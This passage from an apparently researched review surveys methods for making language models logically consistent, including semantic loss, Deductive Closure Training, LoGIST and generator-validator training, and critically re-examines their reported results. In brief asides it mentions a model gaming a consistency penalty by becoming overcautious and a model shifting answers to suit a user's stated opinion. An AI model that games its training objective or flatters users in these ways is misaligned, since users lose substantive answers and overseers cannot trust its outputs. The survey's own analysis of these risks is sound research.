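In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whose discovery counts. Each of the two replies can also be "undefined" if the model gives no usable answer, which makes nine possible combinations. No undefined replies occurred in the experiments.

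Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's proof procedure stays sound and complete when a language model is brought into the logic in this way. A sound procedure derives only what follows from the premises, and a complete one can derive everything that does. Earlier work had proved both properties for this logic under any assignment of truth values to the basic claims. A model's replies count as such an assignment provided that each claim keeps the same value throughout, so the system stores the first result for each claim and reuses it. The proof also assumes that the sentence given to the model means the same as the formula.

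The theorems do not establish whether the model's replies are correct. If the model verifies the claim that penguins can fly and fails to refute it, the system will treat the claim as true and reason from it without making a logical error.

The experiments tested the replies themselves on 400 proposed answers from SimpleQA and 400 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the three models above, asking both questions gave an F1 of 73.6 on SimpleQA and 69.9 on GPQA, compared with 65.7 and 63.3 for a single true-or-false question. F1 here is the average of the scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. But the two-question method gave a definite verdict on only 58% to 59% of the answers, and its F1 excludes the rest.

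Skipping the hardest cases would improve almost any method's score. Allen and colleagues do not report the single question's score on the cases where the two-question method gave a verdict, so the second question may have contributed little to the gain. If F1 is roughly the share of correct verdicts, the two-question method gave correct verdicts on about 41% of all the GPQA answers, and the single question on about 63%. Withholding a verdict is sensible when mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, but it does not increase the number of correct answers the model gives.

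The prompts may also have created many of the contradictions. When they only asked for a verdict, GPT-4o both verified and refuted 6% of the SimpleQA answers. When they instead told it to look for evidence for an answer in one call and build a case against it in the other, the share rose to 56%. Allen and colleagues regard such results as genuine inconsistency in the model's knowledge. Some may be, but a model can argue for whichever side the prompt assigns without its knowledge being inconsistent.

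### What is lost when no belief changes

Allen and colleagues also tried the full system on a store of 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules such as "benzodiazepines are non-addictive". The system derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It found 92 contradictions between the store and GPT-4o's replies, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule had labelled non-addictive. It could still reason about everything else, whereas in ordinary logic a contradiction allows anything to be proved. The paper does not report how many false statements GPT-4o missed, so the test demonstrates the system but does not measure its accuracy.

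Allen and colleagues describe contradictions within the model's own knowledge as "not errors requiring repair". Leaving them alone avoids the mistake that BeliefBank made with the rat, where the solver overturned a correct belief. But it also means that nothing in the store gets corrected. "Valium is non-addictive" stays beside its refutation, and someone who needs to know whether Valium is addictive still has to decide which to believe. The false rule stays too, and will produce the same error for the next benzodiazepine anyone adds.

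The logic also rules out some useful inferences. In ordinary logic, if a patient takes either aspirin or ibuprofen, and does not take aspirin, it follows that the patient takes ibuprofen. This does not follow in the new logic, because the patient might both take and not take aspirin, even if nobody has recorded such a contradiction. Allen and colleagues have not yet tested whether tolerating contradictions leads to better conclusions in practice than repairing them.

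## How is consistency trained into the model's weights?

A constraint solver has to run every time the model answers, and it can only correct answers that someone has collected and linked with rules. Training could instead change the model's weights so that it contradicts itself less often.

Ordinary training scores one answer at a time. The model learns from the label for "a sparrow is a bird" and separately from the label for "a sparrow has feet", and nothing in the score depends on whether the two answers fit together. Consistency training adds a term that does:

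total loss = task loss + λ × penalty for inconsistent answers

The task loss measures how far the answers are from their labels. The penalty measures how much a group of related answers contradict each other, and needs no labels. The number λ sets the balance between the two. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, while a very large λ rewards the model for avoiding contradictions even when that means giving wrong answers.

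### The case for scoring answers in groups

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should use such objectives much more widely. Some failures show up only when answers are compared. For example, a model may change its answer to suit an opinion the user has mentioned, and each reply can look reasonable on its own. They also argue that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that such checks often don't need labels. That matters if developers are running out of new text to train on.

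Pres and colleagues call the formula above the soft version because it penalises the model for breaking a constraint but doesn't forbid it. If the penalty comes from a yes-or-no judgement of sampled answers, the developer can use reinforcement learning, with consistency as the reward. The hard version allows only models that satisfy the constraints. Ordinary training can't enforce this directly, so in practice developers leave the weights unchanged and discard inconsistent answers when the model generates them. In the projection version, the developer looks for the consistent set of answer probabilities closest to the model's current ones and moves the model towards it. The usual shortcut is to sample answers, keep the consistent ones and train the model on them.

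Pres and colleagues concede that a model could avoid the penalty by becoming so cautious that it never says anything that could be contradicted. They therefore recommend keeping the task loss or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. They also accept that consistency training may make a model worse at tasks that need flexibility, and that nobody yet knows when it helps or harms. Their paper is a position paper, so the evidence has to come from other work.

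Training models to be consistent predates today's language models. Minervini and Riedel (2018) trained NLI models on examples generated to make them break logical rules, and Li and colleagues (2019) penalized models during training for breaking such rules. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) used a similar approach for questions that compare two things, and Elazar and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to make matching predictions for paraphrases. These methods reduced contradictions but mostly had little or no effect on accuracy.

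### The semantic loss

The penalty has to measure how badly a set of uncertain answers breaks a constraint. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed the semantic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds. This probability is calculated by treating the answers as independent, each true with the probability the model gives it, and adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of answers that satisfy the constraint.

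Let A be "a sparrow is a bird" and B "a sparrow has feet", with the rule that A implies B. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.3. Three outcomes satisfy the rule:

- A and B both true: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- A false and B true: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- A and B both false: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

The rule therefore holds with probability 0.37, and the loss is −ln 0.37 = 0.99. It is quicker to calculate this probability by subtracting the probability of the one forbidden outcome from 1, which gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.

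Training can reduce this loss by raising the probability of B or lowering the probability of A. The table compares these two changes, and its last column adds the task loss from a label that marks "a sparrow is a bird" as true.

| p(bird) | p(feet) | Rule holds with probability | Semantic loss | With the label for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
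| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.38 |

The semantic loss alone is slightly lower when the model denies that a sparrow is a bird than when it accepts that a sparrow has feet. Adding the label reverses this order. The label therefore determines which of the model's answers should change to satisfy the rule.

Without a label, the model's confidence in each belief determines which one changes more. Networks usually learn by adjusting the log-odds of an answer, so training pushes B up p(B) ÷ (1 − p(A)) times as strongly as it pushes A down. Here the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so training mainly raises "has feet", which is the right correction. If the model were 95% sure that sparrows have no feet, the ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, and training would mainly lower "is a bird". Training always pushes harder on the belief the model holds less confidently, much as a solver gives up the belief with the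 lower weight. In practice, all the answers come from the same network weights, so changing one also changes others in ways this calculation ignores.

The semantic loss is the same for any two rules that mean the same thing, such as "if A then B" and "not A, or B". Penalties based on fuzzy logic, such as the one from 2019, can change when someone rewrites a rule in an equivalent form. Xu and colleagues prove that the semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements of this kind.

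The drawback is that *n* statements have 2ⁿ outcomes to add up. A program can avoid most of this work by first translating the constraint into a compact circuit.

Xu and colleagues tested the loss on image classifiers, using the constraint that each picture belongs to exactly one class. When only 100 of the handwritten digits in the training set were labelled, the loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all of them were labelled, it raised accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.4%. On pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7% with 100 labels and gave no gain when every picture was labelled.

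The constraint pushes the network to assign a single class to each unlabelled picture. It doesn't specify which class, but the few labelled pictures help determine that. When every picture has a label, the constraint adds almost nothing because the labels already satisfy it.

### Teaching a language model rules about animals

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) applied the semantic loss to language models in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent". Contradictions were easy to find in the models they started with. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

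The training data were the facts about seven entities that Kassner and colleagues had used to tune BeliefBank, plus BeliefBank's implications. The test data were BeliefBank's main set, which covers 85 other entities. For each rule, the program prompts the model with every statement in the rule, reads the probability of a "true" answer, and computes the loss. Compiling a rule into a circuit and computing the loss takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

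There is no separate task loss. In the version that Calanzone and colleagues call factual implication, the known truth value of the condition becomes part of the constraint. If the data label "a sparrow is a bird" as true, the constraint permits only the outcome in which a sparrow is a bird and has feet. In the example above, this outcome has a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31, and the model can no longer reduce the loss by lowering the probability that a sparrow is a bird.

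This settles which belief to change, but it also makes the method less distinctive than it seems. The loss −ln(0.9 × 0.3) equals −ln 0.9 − ln 0.3, which is the ordinary training loss for two statements both labeled "true". If the condition is false, the rule has no effect on the conclusion, and the loss is the ordinary one for the condition alone. So for a single implication with a known condition, using the semantic loss is equivalent to applying the rule by hand and training on the conclusion as a new label.

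In the Macaw-large experiment, some training runs used only facts that appear as the condition of a rule. Others used a random subset of all the training facts, including conclusions. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-large, no further training | 81 | 83 |
| Macaw-large corrected by ConCoRD | 91 | 91 |
| Ordinary training on conditions | 3 | 72 |
| Semantic loss on conditions and rules | 96 | 99 |
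| Ordinary training on 5% of all facts | 72 | 82 |
| Semantic loss, 5% of all facts | 81 | 92 |
| Ordinary training on 10% of all facts | 91 | 90 |
| Semantic loss, 10% of all facts | 89 | 93 |
| Ordinary training on 75% of all facts | 97 | 98 |
| Semantic loss, 75% of all facts | 95 | 98 |

Under the same conditions, the model scored 96 with the semantic loss and 3 with ordinary training. But ordinary training didn't include the rules, and its low score had little to do with logic. Most of the facts are false, so the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. When ordinary training included most of the conclusions, the model scored 97, slightly above the best result with the semantic loss. The rules therefore substituted for labels. This helps when someone has rules but few labels, as in the runs with 5% of the facts, but the gain comes from extra knowledge rather than from consistency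 as such.

LoCo-Macaw also beat ConCoRD on both measures and took about a third less time to answer the test questions, since it needs neither an NLI model nor a solver. But the comparison favours LoCo-Macaw, which trained on BeliefBank's rules. Those rules also produced most of the answer key, and ConCoRD had no access to them. The test entities were new, but many of their properties had also appeared in training, and Calanzone and colleagues suggest that this similarity explains why the training helped on the new entities.

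### Consistent in one way, inconsistent in another

Calanzone and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B with different constraints, which shows more clearly what each one contributes. The table below reports implication and negation consistency, both measured against the model's own answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

| Model and training | F1 | Implication consistency | Negation consistency | Perplexity |
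|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no further training | 27 | 45 | 34 | 52 |
| The same with worked examples in the prompt | 53 | 47 | 35 | 52 |
| Llama 2 70B, no further training | 47 | 31 | 13 | 45 |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary training on facts | 21 | 76 | 10 | 117 |
| Llama 2 7B, negation constraint only | 22 | 14 | 48 | 62 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual implications only | 98 | 99 | 1 | 67 |
| Llama 2 7B, both constraints together | 75 | 76 | 82 | 62 |

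The run with only the negation constraint comes closest here to testing consistency alone, because that constraint doesn't determine which of two opposite statements is true. The model's consistency about negation rose from 34 to 48, but its F1 fell from 27 to 22 and it broke far more implications. The paper's text calls the change in F1 an improvement, but its results table shows a fall.

Training on factual implications gave nearly perfect scores for facts and implications, but negation consistency fell to 1%, meaning that the model gave a statement and its negation the same label 99% of the time. The model may have learned to ignore the word "not" or to answer "true" to almost everything, but the published averages don't show which. Answering "true" to almost everything would rarely violate an implication, and it would still score well on F1 if most of the test statements were true.

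Combining the constraints produced the most consistent model overall. This model beat Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, on every measure in the table except perplexity, but its F1 was 23 points lower than with implications alone. Results were similar for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where F1 rose from 45 to 73 and negation consistency from 42 to 80.

Ordinary training is again a weak baseline. Although it used all the facts, it lowered the model's F1 to 21 and more than doubled its perplexity. Damage this severe probably reflects a problem with that training run more than with training on facts in general. Putting worked examples in the prompt did much better.

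Training with the semantic loss also raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B by 19% to 28%, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method does not harm fluency. For Llama 3.1 8B, they list the same perplexity, 78.22, before and after training, which would be surprising if the model's weights had changed.

Two further experiments tested whether the training carries over to new material. In one, the model learned about six broad categories, such as dogs, boats and mammals, and then answered questions about 432 narrower ones. F1 rose from 21 to 72. However, the test included only true facts that the narrower category shares with the broader one, so answering "true" more often would also have raised the score. Consistency on contrapositives ("if it is not an animal, it is not a dog") fell from 84 to 59, which fits that explanation.

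In the other experiment, models trained on BeliefBank judged science explanations in which several statements together imply a conclusion. Models whose training included implications broke fewer of these implications than the original model, even in chains of several steps, but training on negation alone did not help. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on the constraints that matter for the intended use, or on all of them if in doubt. They warn that someone could use the same method to teach a model false rules.

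### The same loss in other neural networks

Language models are an awkward test of the semantic loss, because their answers depend so much on the wording of the question. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, published results in October 2026 for smaller classifiers on 18 tasks, from adding handwritten digits to interpreting driving scenes. They trained each network with and without the semantic loss, which makes the comparison cleaner than the ones above. These are four of the results with constraints written by experts, on a scale of 0 to 100:

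| Task | Consistency without | Consistency with | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking kinds of sushi | 6 | 88 | 16 | 18 |
| Sudoku | 11 | 23 | 74 | 85 |
| Driving scenes with traffic rules | 65 | 81 | 27 | 28 |
| Finding paths on a game map | 86 | 91 | 78 | 77 |

The sushi network went from almost never producing a valid output to usually producing one, but its F1 hardly rose. Sudoku improved by 11 points, which makes sense because a sudoku's rules nearly determine its solution. But sudoku was one of the four tasks whose results varied most from run to run. Averaged over all 18 tasks, F1 rose by less than 1 point.

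The study's main purpose was to test whether language models can write the constraints. When a model wrote a formula equivalent to the experts', F1 again changed little on average, by between 0 and 2 points depending on the model. One formula by Qwen3-8B was so strict that it permitted only 2% of the valid outputs, and training with it lowered consistency by 23 points and F1 by 5. A penalty based on a wrong rule can therefore make a network less consistent.

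Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a hard version of the constraint, in which a final layer gives every forbidden output zero probability and divides the remaining probability among the permitted ones. With the experts' formulas, this made every prediction consistent. The average F1 was 73, compared with 71 for the unconstrained networks, although the two designs also differed in other ways. The difference in F1 varied widely between tasks. On one digit-multiplication task, F1 was 98 with the layer and 71 without it, while on a set of pictures in 100 classes it was 35 with the layer and 52 without.

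These networks were trained on labelled examples, as in the tests where Xu and colleagues labelled every picture. Making the outputs valid may have improved accuracy so little because the networks had already learned from the labels most of what the rules could add.

### Training on claims with "and", "or" and "not"

Consistency can also improve without a penalty. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) had models check claims against facts retrieved from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Some claims combined simpler ones. If a model accepts that Paris is in France and rejects that Rome is in Spain, it should reject "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" and accept the same sentence with "or". They measured consistency by whether the verdict on the combined claim follows from the verdicts on its parts, and whether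 it stays the same after changes that make no logical difference, such as swapping the two halves.

Consistency on this measure was poor, especially for complex claims. Slides by the researchers, also titled *Logical consistency of large language models in fact-checking*, appear to give these scores for Llama 2 13B before any further training:

| Facts from | Type of claim | Accuracy | Consistency |
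|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | Single facts and their negations | 90% | 81% |
| Freebase | Two facts joined by "and" | 61% | 67% |
| NELL | Single facts and their negations | 88% | 76% |
| NELL | Two facts joined by "and" | 38% | 69% |

In the last row, the model's verdicts on these claims agreed with its other verdicts much more often than with the facts.

Ghosh and colleagues then improved consistency by training on claims with the relevant facts in the prompt. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), they saved computing time by using methods that update only a small part of the model. This is ordinary training on labelled examples. Correct labels for "p", "q" and "p and q" never contradict each other, so a model that learns to reproduce them also becomes more consistent. The gain in consistency could therefore be a result of better accuracy rather than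 its cause.

### Showing the model the logic behind the words

LoGIST, a method from October 2026, gives the model information about the logical structure of a problem. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) took problems where the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given some facts and rules. They rewrote the rules without changing their meaning, for example turning "if Aurora studies cinema, she appreciates film history" into "Aurora does not study cinema, or she appreciates film history".

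OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their verdicts on 21% to 38% of the problems when the rules appeared in a mixture of such forms, about 20 percentage points more than when they answered the original problem twice. Explaining the rewriting rules in the prompt made little difference. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

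LoGIST turns each problem into a decision diagram, a chart for checking statements one at a time in a fixed order until the result is settled. For "if A then B", the chart starts with A. The rule holds if A is false; otherwise, the next step is to check B, and the rule holds only if B is true. "Not A, or B" produces the same chart. A small network converts the chart into a list of numbers, and extra layers in the language model combine these numbers with the text. The model therefore receives the same signal about a problem's logic however the problem is worded, but the training does not penalise inconsistent answers.

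Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems that used only plain "if" rules, then tested it on 900 new problems in their original form and in four rewritten forms. They used three training methods: imitation of written solutions, and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, that reward a correct final answer. The table averages the results over the four rewritten forms. "Changed verdicts" is the share of problems on which the model's verdict differed from its verdict on the original wording.

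| Training | Changed verdicts | Accuracy, rewritten problems | Accuracy, original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20% | 62.0% | 68.3% |
| Imitation with LoGIST | 16% | 63.8% | 69.3% |
| PPO | 31% | 61.1% | 71.0% |
| PPO with LoGIST | 15% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| GRPO | 36% | 61.2% | 70.2% |
| GRPO with LoGIST | 20% | 65.8% | 73.0% |

Under PPO, LoGIST cut the share of changed verdicts from 31% to 15%. Accuracy rose by only about 4 points on the rewritten problems and did not improve on the original ones. One reason is that training can make two verdicts agree by changing the correct one. When Liu and colleagues compared o3's answers to two rewritten forms of the same problems, 12.5% went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. Picking one of each pair of answers at random would have made them agree but left average accuracy unchanged.

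LoGIST did better than that, and its gains carried over to other logic problems. On FOLIO, a human-written dataset, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.5% under PPO and from 62.1% to 65.0% under GRPO. All these problems give the model the premises, so the results show better deduction but provide little evidence of whether the model knows more facts.

The extra information alone did not produce the gain. When Liu and colleagues described the decision diagram in words in the prompt, accuracy on problems with mixed rewriting barely changed under imitation training (63.5% to 63.9%), and the share of changed verdicts rose from 19% to 21%. The small network that reads the diagrams also needed its own training to recognize which diagrams share the same structure. Without that training, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.5% on the mixed problems under GRPO, compared with 59.0% with no diagrams and 62.0%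 with the full method.

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues built the diagrams from exact logical formulas, which real questions don't come with. So they also had the original Llama 3.1 8B extract the formulas from the text. Only about 74% of its formulas for the mixed problems had the right structure, but accuracy on those problems under GRPO fell just from 66.8% to 65.6%, still above the 62.7% without LoGIST.

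## Can a model learn from conclusions it has made consistent itself?

The training methods above used rules or labels from outside the model. In Deductive Closure Training (DCT), the model instead writes a group of related statements, a program picks truth values that make them consistent, and the model trains on the result. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. It starts from the observation that a model may fail to give Charlie Chaplin's age at death, but can work it out if the prompt includes the years he was born and died. DCT has the model draw such conclusions during training, so that it can later give them without those facts in the prompt.

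### One seed, eight assignments

DCT begins with a seed statement. The model writes several implications of the seed and several similar statements that contradict it, then estimates the probability that each statement is true. DCT uses these probabilities, multiplied together, to score every way of labeling the statements true or false. It discards the inconsistent labelings and keeps the most probable one left. The model then trains on the statements labeled true. For fact-checking, it also learns to answer "false" to the statements labeled false.

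An assignment counts as consistent if the seed is false, or if the seed and its implications are true and its contradictions are false. One seed in the paper is that country music originated in the United Kingdom. Suppose the implication is that it originated in Europe and the contradiction is that it originated in the United States. With invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, the five permitted assignments score as follows:

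| Seed (UK) | Implication (Europe) | Contradiction (US) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |
| false | true | true | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| false | true | false | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024 |
| false | false | true | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = **0.224** |
| false | false | false | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

If it judged each statement separately, the model would answer that country music comes from the UK, not from Europe, and from the US. That assignment has the highest probability of the eight (0.336), but the rule forbids it. The most probable permitted assignment rejects the seed, that country music comes from the UK, even though the model gave it a probability above one half. All three labels are then correct.

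In the second row, the check accepts that country music originated in both Europe and the US, because it compares the statements only with the seed, not with each other. Rejecting the seed therefore satisfies every constraint.

This makes the method sensitive to bad implications. Suppose the model is 90% sure that an orange is a fruit, wrongly writes "an orange is an apple" as an implication, and gives that a probability of 0.05. Accepting both scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, while rejecting both scores 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. DCT would then train the model to deny that an orange is a fruit. BeliefBank's solver could break a rule and take a penalty, but DCT treats every relation as certain.

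Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 generated implications and contradictions by hand and found that 74 were valid and 26 were not. In an optional step, the model checks each relation again. This step kept 33 of the 100, of which 27 were valid, so it removed most of the invalid relations but also most of the valid ones.

### Where do the seeds come from?

Seeds can come from a trusted source, such as a set of labelled facts. The program then fixes them as true and drops any generated statement that conflicts with them. A seed can also be an edit, a statement the user wants the model to treat as true from now on. The program fixes an edit as true even if it is false. In both cases the training adds outside information, so better answers may come only from that information.

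If the model writes the seeds itself, the program can overturn them, as in the example about country music. Only this version tests whether consistency can make a model more accurate without new facts, though its prompts still contain a few labelled examples that show the model what to do.

### What the ablation credits to consistency

The main test used Llama-2-7B on CREAK, the set of true-or-false claims also used to test maieutic prompting. For the version without outside facts, the model wrote 93 different seeds, which grew to 586 statements. Each result is an average over three runs.

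| Method | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | none | 71.7% |
| Training on its own seeds only | 93 | 80.0% ± 4.6 |
| Full method | 586 | 83.5% ± 3.0 |
| Full method without the consistency step | 586 | 77.5% ± 2.8 |
| Full method with relations checked again | 313 | 83.7% ± 2.2 |

The full method gained 11.8 points over prompting. Training on seeds that the model itself rated as probably true gave 8.3 of those points, and the remaining 3.5 are within the margin of error. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from self-labelling.

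The comparison with the fourth row is more favorable to the consistency step. Without that step, accuracy fell by 6 points, to slightly below the result for seeds alone. One possible explanation is that the extra statements contain many mistakes, and the consistency step keeps them from lowering accuracy. But each version was run only three times, and the ranges of their results nearly overlap.

Akyürek and colleagues also do not explain how the version in the fourth row labelled its statements. If it marked all the implications true and all the contradictions false, it lacked the model's probability estimates as well as the constraint, and some of the 6 points would be due to the estimates.

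A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, such as that the actor Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so the "both false" column below can be worked out from the published figures.

| Method | Both called true | Both called false | Both right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
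| Full method | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

The full method made the model much less likely to accept both claims in a pair, which Akyürek and colleagues present as better coherence. But more than half of that drop was offset by a rise in pairs where the model rejected both. Training seems to have made the model more inclined to answer "false", as well as better at telling the claims apart. The full method was only 0.8 points more accurate than seeds alone, a difference of four claims out of 500.

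The clearest comparison comes from a version in which the model had access to the test claims but not their labels. The model generated facts related to each claim, and training on those facts gave 84.5% accuracy. Adding the facts' implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3%, and checking the logical relations again raised it to 85.5%. The margins of error were at most half a point, so adding implications and contradictions probably helped, but by only about 1 point and only after the extra check. Applying the same consistency procedure to each test claim at answer time, without training, gave 77.7%.

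### Edits and reversed facts

DCT did better at getting a model to apply new facts to related questions. The test used counterfactual facts, called edits, and questions that required combining each edit with other information. After ordinary training on ten edits, Llama-2-7B answered 0.7% of these questions as the edits required. Training on implications the model wrote raised this to 20.0%, and having it recall related facts before writing them raised it to 41.7%. With 1,000 edits, the best version of DCT reached only 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for ordinary training.

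These scores measure agreement with the edits, many of which are false. In the hand check, only 30% to 36% of the implications the model generated followed strictly from the edit, although 69% to 78% were plausible, so the model was learning associations as well as deductions. For example, one edit associated the basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, and the model inferred that he was born there.

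A model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often cannot say who Karen Lawrence's child is. DCT raised accuracy on such reversed questions from 2.2% to 48.3%, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. DCT helped less with descriptions of people. When the training sentences began with the person's name, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 3.7% to 10.7%.

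Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) got much better results with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. After ordinary training on names followed by descriptions, the model scored near zero when it had to find the name from the description. Adding inferences that a model had drawn from the training text raised the score to nearly perfect. One of the prompts used to generate these inferences explicitly asked for rephrasings and reversals, and the test offered a choice of names, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable. Similar training also helped with syllogisms in invented words, but barely helped with categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

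In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model learns which implications are worth writing. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage, trained it on text it wrote about the passage, and then asked it questions without showing it the passage again.

| Training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% |
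| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% |
| The passage and implications after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded implications that led to right answers, so it needed questions with known answers. This replaced DCT's consistency check with an outside measure of accuracy. Zweiger and colleagues argue that methods relying on a model's own judgement are limited by how good that judgement is, and they consider learning from external data more promising. Their model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

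Writing out a conclusion during training does not guarantee that a model can use it in further reasoning. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, taught a two-billion-parameter model invented rules about a battery by training it on its own solutions, keeping only those with the right final answer. One version of the model had seen a worked solution while writing its own, and the other had seen only the rules. Both versions later got 87.5% of simple questions with new numbers right. When a question required using the same rule twice in a row, the version that had seen worked solutions got 23.6% right and the other got 58.3%. The gap was smaller with a second batch of training data, and smaller again when the weaker version trained for longer.

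All three studies gave the model trusted text or rules. They support the idea that training on conclusions helps a model learn new facts, but they don't test whether a model can correct its old beliefs by itself.

### When must accuracy rise?

Akyürek and colleagues also argue mathematically that training on self-written text can make a model more accurate. Their argument covers a simplified version of DCT with no consistency step. The model writes a seed question and answer, then one further question and answer based on them. It trains on unlimited data of this kind until it has learned the data perfectly.

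Take one question, and let *p* be the probability that the model answers it correctly before training. Let *s* be the probability that the seed behind it was right, *h* the probability of a correct answer with a right seed in the prompt, and *w* the same with a wrong seed. After training, the probability of a correct answer is the average over the seeds:

new *p* = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

The proof leaves out the second term, which can't be negative, so accuracy on this question cannot fall if *s* × *h* is at least *p*. To meet this condition, the paper assumes that the seeds are right with probability at least *s*, and that right seeds raise the chance of a correct answer by a factor of at least 1/*s*. The proposition is that accuracy must rise, but the proof shows only that it cannot fall. Accuracy does rise if either value is above its assumed minimum, or if wrong seeds sometimes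 lead to right answers.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *h* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.2. If 80% of the seeds are right, the new probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. If 60% are right, the probability stays at 0.50, and if 40% are right, it falls to 0.40.

Since *h* can't exceed 1, the first assumption requires *s* to be at least as large as *p*. The seeds must be at least as reliable as the model already is on the question, so the guarantee mostly concerns questions that are harder than the seeds. Such questions may be common, because a model asked to list facts will tend to list well-known ones. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 93 seeds were true. Even that average wouldn't show whether the assumption holds, because *s* covers only the seeds that lead to a particular question. For example, a model that thinks whales are fish is likely to reach the question of whether whales have gills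 from a false seed about whales.

The second assumption has more support, at least when the related fact is directly relevant to the question. Lampinen and colleagues found that models can often draw conclusions from facts in the prompt that they cannot draw from memory. But a correct but irrelevant fact may not help at all. A seed that is right only 70% of the time must raise the chance of a correct answer by a factor of 1.43, for example from 0.5 to 0.71. Nobody has measured this factor for the CREAK questions.

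The argument therefore explains how a model could gain from training on its own conclusions, but it doesn't depend on those conclusions being consistent. This fits the CREAK results, where the version without the consistency step still beat prompting by about 6 points.

### Keeping only the answers the model endorses

A simpler method has the model check its own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "false" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) call the first role the generator and the second the validator. They keep the cases where the two agree and train the model on both responses, then use the improved model to produce new data for another round.

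A validator that always says "correct" would agree with everything, so the researchers also ask for a deliberately wrong answer. For factual questions, the model writes one correct and one misleading answer, such as "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name. It then sees both in random order and must pick the correct one. The pair is consistent if the model picks the answer it offered as correct, so guessing would score 50%.

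Across several tasks, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and Alpaca-30B, an open model, about 60%. Three rounds of training raised Alpaca's consistency to 94%. The table shows two of the six tasks. In the planning task, the model must change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that the sum equals a new target. "Unfiltered" means training on all the model's responses, including the inconsistent ones.

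| Task | Training | Consistent | Generator right | Validator right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | None | 79.9% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Factual questions | Unfiltered | 74.8% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Factual questions | One round | 92.8% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Factual questions | Three rounds | 96.4% | 67.5% | 69.6% |
| Planning sums | None | 71.2% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Planning sums | Unfiltered | 71.9% | 43.4% | 97.1% |
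| Planning sums | One round | 82.4% | 63.1% | 96.5% |
| Planning sums | Three rounds | 97.0% | 47.5% | 96.3% |

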